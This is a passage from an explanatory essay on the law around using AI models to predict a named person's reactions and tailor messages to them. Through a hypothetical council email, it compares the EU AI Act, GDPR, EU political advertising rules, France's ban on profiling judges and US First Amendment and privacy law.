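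This procedure removed an advantage that one side might have had, intended or not. The Commission's work is good evidence that testing finds faults in a question, but because it relied largely on interviews and group discussions, it is weak evidence of how much those faults matter. Such methods can reveal confusion and suspicion, but not how many votes the old wording would have changed.

A council could do something similar on a small scale. A clerk with no stake in the closure could write the description of the plan that goes to every councillor, then show it to a few residents and ask what they think will happen if the plan passes. If they can't say where the traffic will go, the description is inadequate. This check would catch an omission that a search for loaded words would miss. The clerk could also set the order of the votes, because an officer who controls the order may be able to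 get the result they want without persuading anyone.

A neutral question doesn't change the messages that surround it. During the 2016 campaign, Vote Leave, the official campaign for leaving, aimed Facebook adverts at selected groups of voters, some about immigration and others about bullfighting or polar bears. All of these voters then read the Commission's balanced question. Similarly, Hart may read the clerk's fair description after a week of emails from the officer, or may not read it at all.

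### Publishing every version

The public first saw many of those adverts together in July 2018, two years after the vote, when a House of Commons committee published copies that Facebook had supplied. Anyone could then compare what the campaign had told animal lovers with what it had told people worried about immigration. Facebook has since opened a searchable library of political adverts, which lets critics make such comparisons while a campaign is still running.

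Publishing all the versions makes it riskier for a sender to tell different people incompatible things. If the officer's emails to all five councillors went into a shared folder before the vote, Hart could see that Lind's email mentioned the diversion and hers didn't. The councillors would check one another's emails for omissions, which takes no technical skill. The rule would still allow honest differences, such as describing the new kerbs in more detail to a councillor who uses a wheelchair.

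The officer could respond by making the case over the phone, or by sending everyone the same email with an opening that only Hart will find reassuring. Publication may also make an officer less willing to admit doubts about a plan, because everyone will read the email.

When the sender writes to only one person, there are no other versions to publish. Hart would then have to compare her email with the full plan or with the drafts that the officer rejected. The council can publish the plan, but the rejected drafts exist only on the officer's computer, and the officer could delete them unless a rule requires keeping them.

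## What the law prohibits and permits

Neither the European Union nor the United States generally bans predicting how a person will react and choosing words accordingly, but their laws restrict parts of the practice, such as recording someone's political opinions or harassing them. As an example, suppose Councillor Hart's town is in the EU and the officer used an AI system to model her and choose the email about Mill Street.

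### The EU AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, has banned some manipulative AI since February 2025. Article 5(1)(a) prohibits the sale or use of an AI system when all of these conditions hold:

- **Technique.** The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- **Distortion.** The techniques materially distort someone's behaviour, or aim to, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The person therefore takes a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
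- **Harm.** The decision causes significant harm to that person or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

The maximum fine for a company is €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explain how the European Commission interprets each condition. They recommend a narrow reading because the fines are high, but they don't bind the courts.

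The officer's email could meet the condition on technique. The Commission's examples include a system that uses someone's personal data to tailor highly persuasive messages to them, and "misdirection", which draws attention to one thing so that people don't notice another. The officer did something similar by putting the Bridge Road diversion where Hart was unlikely to read it. Telling Hart about the tailoring might not be a defence, since the ban also covers techniques that people notice but can't resist. The officer might do better to argue that the AI system only ranked the drafts and that a human sent the email.

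Distortion requires a substantial effect. The small average gain from personalisation that Hackenburg and colleagues found with political chatbots would hardly qualify. Hiding the diversion might qualify, because the European Commission thinks an informed decision requires knowledge of the options and their risks and benefits. Authorities would normally ask how an average member of the targeted group would respond, but the Commission allows them to consider the individual when the manipulation is highly personalised. This matters if a phrase affects Hart and nobody else. Authorities don't need to prove that the officer meant to manipulate her, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* points out.

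The email would not cause enough harm to be banned. The Commission interprets the ban as covering serious physical, psychological, financial or economic harm, and considers how severe and lasting the harm is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. Harm to the residents of Bridge Road would count, but some extra traffic on Saturdays for six months is mild and reversible. A misinformed vote or an embarrassing outburst would not usually be enough either. The guidelines exclude manipulative systems that are unlikely to cause significant harm, so the officer's email could be manipulative by most philosophers' definitions and still be legal under Article 5.

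A tailored letter could meet every condition if the stakes were higher. Suppose an employer uses an AI system to write to a worker who has complained about a dangerous machine. The letter hides a known fault, she withdraws the complaint, and the machine injures her hand.

Article 5(1)(b) prohibits AI systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a "specific social or economic situation". Like Article 5(1)(a), it requires distortion of behaviour and significant harm, but authorities don't have to show that the system impaired an informed decision. The Commission interprets "social or economic situation" as covering vulnerable groups, such as people in extreme poverty, but not unique personal characteristics. Loneliness and grievances don't qualify because anyone can experience them, although exploiting them may still break Article 5(1)(a). An opinion model mostly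 reveals individual weaknesses of this kind, such as a fear of conflict or an old quarrel. Article 5(1)(b) wouldn't cover a system that exploits Hart's reading habits, although it would cover one that exploits an elderly person's cognitive decline.

#### What changed in 2026

Amendments to the EU's AI Act entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). They left Article 5(1)(a) and (b) unchanged and added bans on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. These bans took effect on 2 December, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026).

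The ban on sexual images depends on whether the person depicted consented and does not require proof of distortion or significant harm. Legislators could take the same approach to shadow twins by prohibiting AI systems that simulate an identifiable person's reactions without that person's explicit consent. Such a rule would need exceptions, since it could otherwise forbid a historian's chatbot or a mediator's preparation.

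The amendments also postponed the duties, such as risk management and human oversight, that apply to many "high-risk" AI systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the text published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. The high-risk list includes systems that employers use to decide on promotion or dismissal, and systems intended to influence how people vote in elections and referendums. A councillor's vote in committee is not a vote in an election or referendum, so the officer's system would probably not be on the list.

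### Data protection in the EU

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts what organisations do with personal data. It applies without proof of significant harm, so it covers much more of the practice than Article 5 of the EU AI Act does.

Article 9 of the GDPR generally prohibits processing data that reveal someone's political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, or trade union membership. One exception covers data that the person has "manifestly made public". Hart's speeches probably qualify, but her private messages don't, so the officer would need her explicit consent or another exception to use the messages.

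It is less clear whether the exception covers opinions that the model infers. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2022 that Article 9 protects data that reveal sensitive facts indirectly. Max Schrems, a privacy campaigner, had mentioned his sexual orientation at a public event, and in 2024 the Court held that this did not entitle Meta to use other data about it for personalised advertising. By similar reasoning, Hart's public speeches about shops may not entitle the officer to combine them with other data to predict opinions she has never expressed.

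Processing even public data requires a legal basis under Article 6. A lobbyist could claim a legitimate interest, which a regulator would weigh against Hart's interests and rights. Public authorities can't rely on that basis when carrying out their tasks, so the officer would have to show that modelling Hart was necessary for a public task with a basis in law. That would be hard because an ordinary email could have described the plan.

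The GDPR also makes it difficult to legally keep the model secret. Under Article 14, an organisation that obtains personal data from someone other than the person concerned must tell that person where the data came from and what it is using the data for. It must do this within a month, and no later than its first message if it uses the data to communicate with that person. The article makes an exception where giving notice would take disproportionate effort, but writing to one councillor takes very little. When the data come from Hart's own messages to the council, Article 13 requires the council to tell her before using them for a new purpose. An officer who obeyed these rules would have to tell Hart that the council was using her data to predict her reactions.

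Article 21 then lets her object on grounds relating to her particular situation. The council would have to stop unless it could show compelling reasons that outweighed her interests, or needed the data for a legal claim. The right to object to direct marketing is absolute and includes profiling for that purpose, but a council officer's email about a traffic trial is probably not marketing. In practice, both rights depend on whether the sender has given notice.

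Bonagiri and colleagues identify other weaknesses in the law. People can ask an organisation for their data and have mistakes corrected, but this is difficult when the data are part of a model's internal state or a simulated response that nobody saved. An organisation may also claim that it modelled a type of person, such as "workers like Maya", and then use the result to decide how to treat Maya. The GDPR's protection against automated decisions also helps little, because it applies to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that software makes alone, and a person usually decides to send the letter.

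#### The exemption for personal activity

The GDPR does not apply to individuals engaged in a "purely personal or household activity". This exemption would almost certainly cover Baldeo's son, as well as a neighbour who asked a chatbot how to word a note about noise.

The exemption for personal or household activities might not cover the residents' committee secretary. In 2018 the Court of Justice considered the notes that Jehovah's Witnesses in Finland made during door-to-door visits, which could include people's religious beliefs and family circumstances. The preachers were volunteers and kept the notes to help them on later visits, but the Court held that the exemption did not apply because preaching to strangers extended beyond their private lives. A secretary who models a neighbour on behalf of a committee is in a similar position, though no court appears to have decided such a case.

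The AI Act similarly exempts people who use an AI system for purely personal, non-professional purposes from their obligations, but the company that supplies the system keeps its own. The European Commission does not regard criminal activity as purely personal, so someone who used a chatbot to blackmail a neighbour could not claim the exemption.

The GDPR may change. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) describes a package of amendments to the GDPR, cookie rules and the AI Act that the Commission proposed in November 2025. The AI Act amendments adopted in July 2026 state that they do not affect the GDPR.

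### EU rules on political advertising

Regulation 2024/900, which has applied in full since October 2025, is stricter than the GDPR on targeted online political advertising. According to the European Commission's summary, an advertiser may target people using only data collected from them, and only with their explicit consent. The regulation also prohibits profiling based on special categories of data, including political opinions. So a political advertiser could not use a model of Hart's political opinions to target her, even if she consented.

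It is hard to say whether a private message counts as political advertising. The regulation defines the term broadly to cover messages sent "by any means", normally for payment, through an organisation's in-house work or as part of a campaign, if they are designed and likely to influence an election, a referendum or a legislative or regulatory process. It also covers messages on behalf of political actors unless they are purely private or commercial. Sending an advertisement to one specific person can count as targeting.

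Read literally, this could include a lobbyist's email asking a legislator to amend a bill. But lobbying and advertising are different activities, and many of the regulation's duties make little sense for a letter. For example, advertisers must label their advertisements and say who paid for them, but a lobbyist's signed letter on a company's letterhead already does this in substance. A court would probably be more willing to apply the regulation to 10,000 tailored emails than to one. The regulation does not treat opinions people express in a personal capacity as political advertising, so a resident could write to Hart without worrying about it.

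### France's ban on profiling judges

France has a rare law against modelling named people. Article 33 of its justice reform law of 23 March 2019 prohibits reusing the identity data of judges and court clerks if the purpose or effect is "to evaluate, analyse, compare or predict" their actual or supposed professional practices. The maximum penalty is five years in prison and a fine of €300,000.

The law followed a 2016 decision to publish French court rulings online in bulk. That year the lawyer Michaël Benesty used software to compare administrative judges, and reported that they differed widely in how often they rejected appeals against deportation orders. Many judges objected to such comparisons. When the Constitutional Council upheld the ban in March 2019, it said that parliament wanted to prevent people from using rulings to profile judges, which could lead to pressure on the judges or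 to litigants choosing a court strategically.

Critics, including legal technology companies and academics, replied that the ban shielded judges from legitimate scrutiny. If one judge rejects nearly every asylum seeker and another on the same court accepts half of them, the public has reason to know. The ban may also favour insiders, because a lawyer who has appeared before a judge for 20 years knows which arguments work, and a newcomer can't use software to find out.

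The law's most important feature for tailored wording is that it applies to the model, not the message. A lawyer who used published rulings to build a model of a French judge's opinions could break the law before writing a brief, even if the brief turned out to be honest, and the prosecutor would not have to show that the brief manipulated anyone. This also makes the ban very broad, since it applies equally to a researcher looking for racial bias and a lawyer looking for a judge's weaknesses.

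A similar law for legislators would be harder to defend. Voters need to compare politicians' records and predict what they will do in office, and a ban on analysing those records would make this harder. The ban would also be easy to evade, because a sender can privately build a model from public speeches. A narrower law could permit analysis but prohibit using a model to choose messages to the person it represents, but the authorities would then have to find out how the sender chose the words.

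### The United States

American law is more permissive, mainly because the First Amendment protects persuasion. The Supreme Court considered a similar practice in *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011). Pharmacies sold data companies records of what individual doctors prescribed. The companies supplied reports to drug manufacturers, whose sales representatives used them to decide which doctors to visit and what to say. Vermont prohibited selling the records for marketing, or using them in marketing, without the doctor's consent.

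The Court struck down the law six to three. It held that Vermont had restricted speech because of its content and the identity of the speaker, since researchers and others could still use the same records. Vermont argued that tailored sales visits led doctors to make bad decisions. The majority answered that "the fear that speech might persuade provides no lawful basis for quieting it". A law that prohibited lobbyists from using opinion models to write truthful letters would face the same objection, probably more strongly, because the Constitution protects political speech more than advertising.

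*Sorrell* leaves some room for regulation. The Court suggested that a broader privacy law restricting nearly everyone's access to the records would have been a different case. Legislators may therefore have more success with general limits on collecting data than with limits on tailoring messages. The government can also still punish fraud, defamation and true threats. A town can set rules for its own staff, because the Court held in 2006 that the First Amendment does not protect what public employees say as part of their official duties. An American council could forbid its officers to model councillors, even if the state could not forbid lobbyists to do so.

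#### Privacy laws

Most general privacy laws are state laws. California's Consumer Privacy Act comes closest to covering opinion models. It treats inferences as personal information if they are used to create a profile of someone's preferences, psychological trends, predispositions, behaviour or attitudes. Californians can ask a business for this information and, with exceptions, have it deleted.

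But the act applies mainly to larger businesses and those that trade in personal data, and exempts government agencies and most non-profit organisations. It also excludes much publicly available information, so a politician's speeches receive little protection. Its list of sensitive data includes religious beliefs and union membership but not political opinions. California added regulations on automated decisions in January 2026, with the main duties due to start a year later. They cover significant decisions about matters such as jobs, housing and healthcare, which do not include how to word a letter.

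#### Harassment and election laws

Laws against harassment and stalking usually require repeated conduct, a threat or serious distress. They could apply to an abuser who keeps provoking his partner, but would rarely cover one email that makes a neighbour lose his temper. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), a man had sent hundreds of unwanted Facebook messages to a singer. The Supreme Court held that the state can punish such messages as threats only if it proves at least that the sender consciously disregarded the risk that they would seem threatening.

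The First Amendment does not protect "fighting words", which are face-to-face insults likely to provoke an immediate violent reaction. Under *Chaplinsky v. New Hampshire* (1942), the test is how an average person would react. A sentence that sounds harmless to everyone except its target would therefore not count as fighting words, and an opinion model is most useful to a provoker for finding such sentences.

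Many states have passed election laws against deceptive AI-generated images, audio and video of candidates. These laws target fabrication, so they don't cover a truthful message tailored to one voter. Even so, they have faced First Amendment challenges. In October 2024, before the presidential election, a federal judge blocked most of a California law on deceptive election content.

### Four situations compared

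Suppose a sender in each of these situations builds an opinion model and uses it to word a message that contains no false statements.

| Sender and target | EU AI Act | Other EU rules | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lobbyist and legislator | Legal unless significant harm is likely | GDPR requires notice and a legal basis; advertising rules may apply | Mostly protected speech; lobbyists may have to register |
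| Foreign agency and official | Probably exempt as national security | Hard to enforce | Agents working in the country may have to register |
| Employer and employee | Legal unless significant harm is likely | GDPR requires notice and a legal basis; union views have extra protection | Labour law bans threats and spying on organisers |
| One private person and another | User exempt if the use is purely personal | GDPR exempt if purely personal | Harassment law, usually for repeated conduct or threats |

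The two legal systems differ most in how they treat the lobbyist. In the EU, the lobbyist must tell the legislator about the data processing and may have to stop if the legislator objects. In the United States, federal lobbying law requires many lobbyists to disclose their clients and the issues they work on, but not how they choose their words.

Laws have the least practical effect on a foreign agency. The US Foreign Agents Registration Act requires people who do political work in the country for a foreign government to register and to label material they distribute, but it does little against an agency that writes from abroad under a false name. The United Kingdom's National Security Act 2023 addresses the practice more directly, because its offence of foreign interference can cover information that someone presents misleadingly for a foreign power, "even if some or all of the information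 is true". The authorities would still have to identify and arrest the sender, so the staff of an organisation such as GoLaxy face little risk while they stay in China.

Employees in the EU have relatively strong protection on paper. An employer that predicts whether a warehouse worker will join a union is processing specially protected data, and it can rarely rely on her consent because she may be afraid to refuse. American labour law protects most private-sector employees who organise with colleagues over their working conditions, and forbids employers to threaten them or spy on their organising. But it allows employers to argue against a union if they make no threats or promises. An employer that built its model by monitoring organisers could break the law, while one that used a worker's ordinary emails to write a persuasive notice might not.

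Private people have the fewest duties. Both EU exemptions exist for good reasons, since few people would want a regulator to inspect how a son asks his mother for permission to go to a coffee shop. But some of the worst uses also happen at home, where criminal law matters more than rules on AI or data. In 2015, England and Wales made controlling or coercive behaviour in an intimate or family relationship a crime. The offence depends on repeated conduct with a serious effect on the victim, so prosecutors don't have to prove that an abuser used software to help him choose his words.
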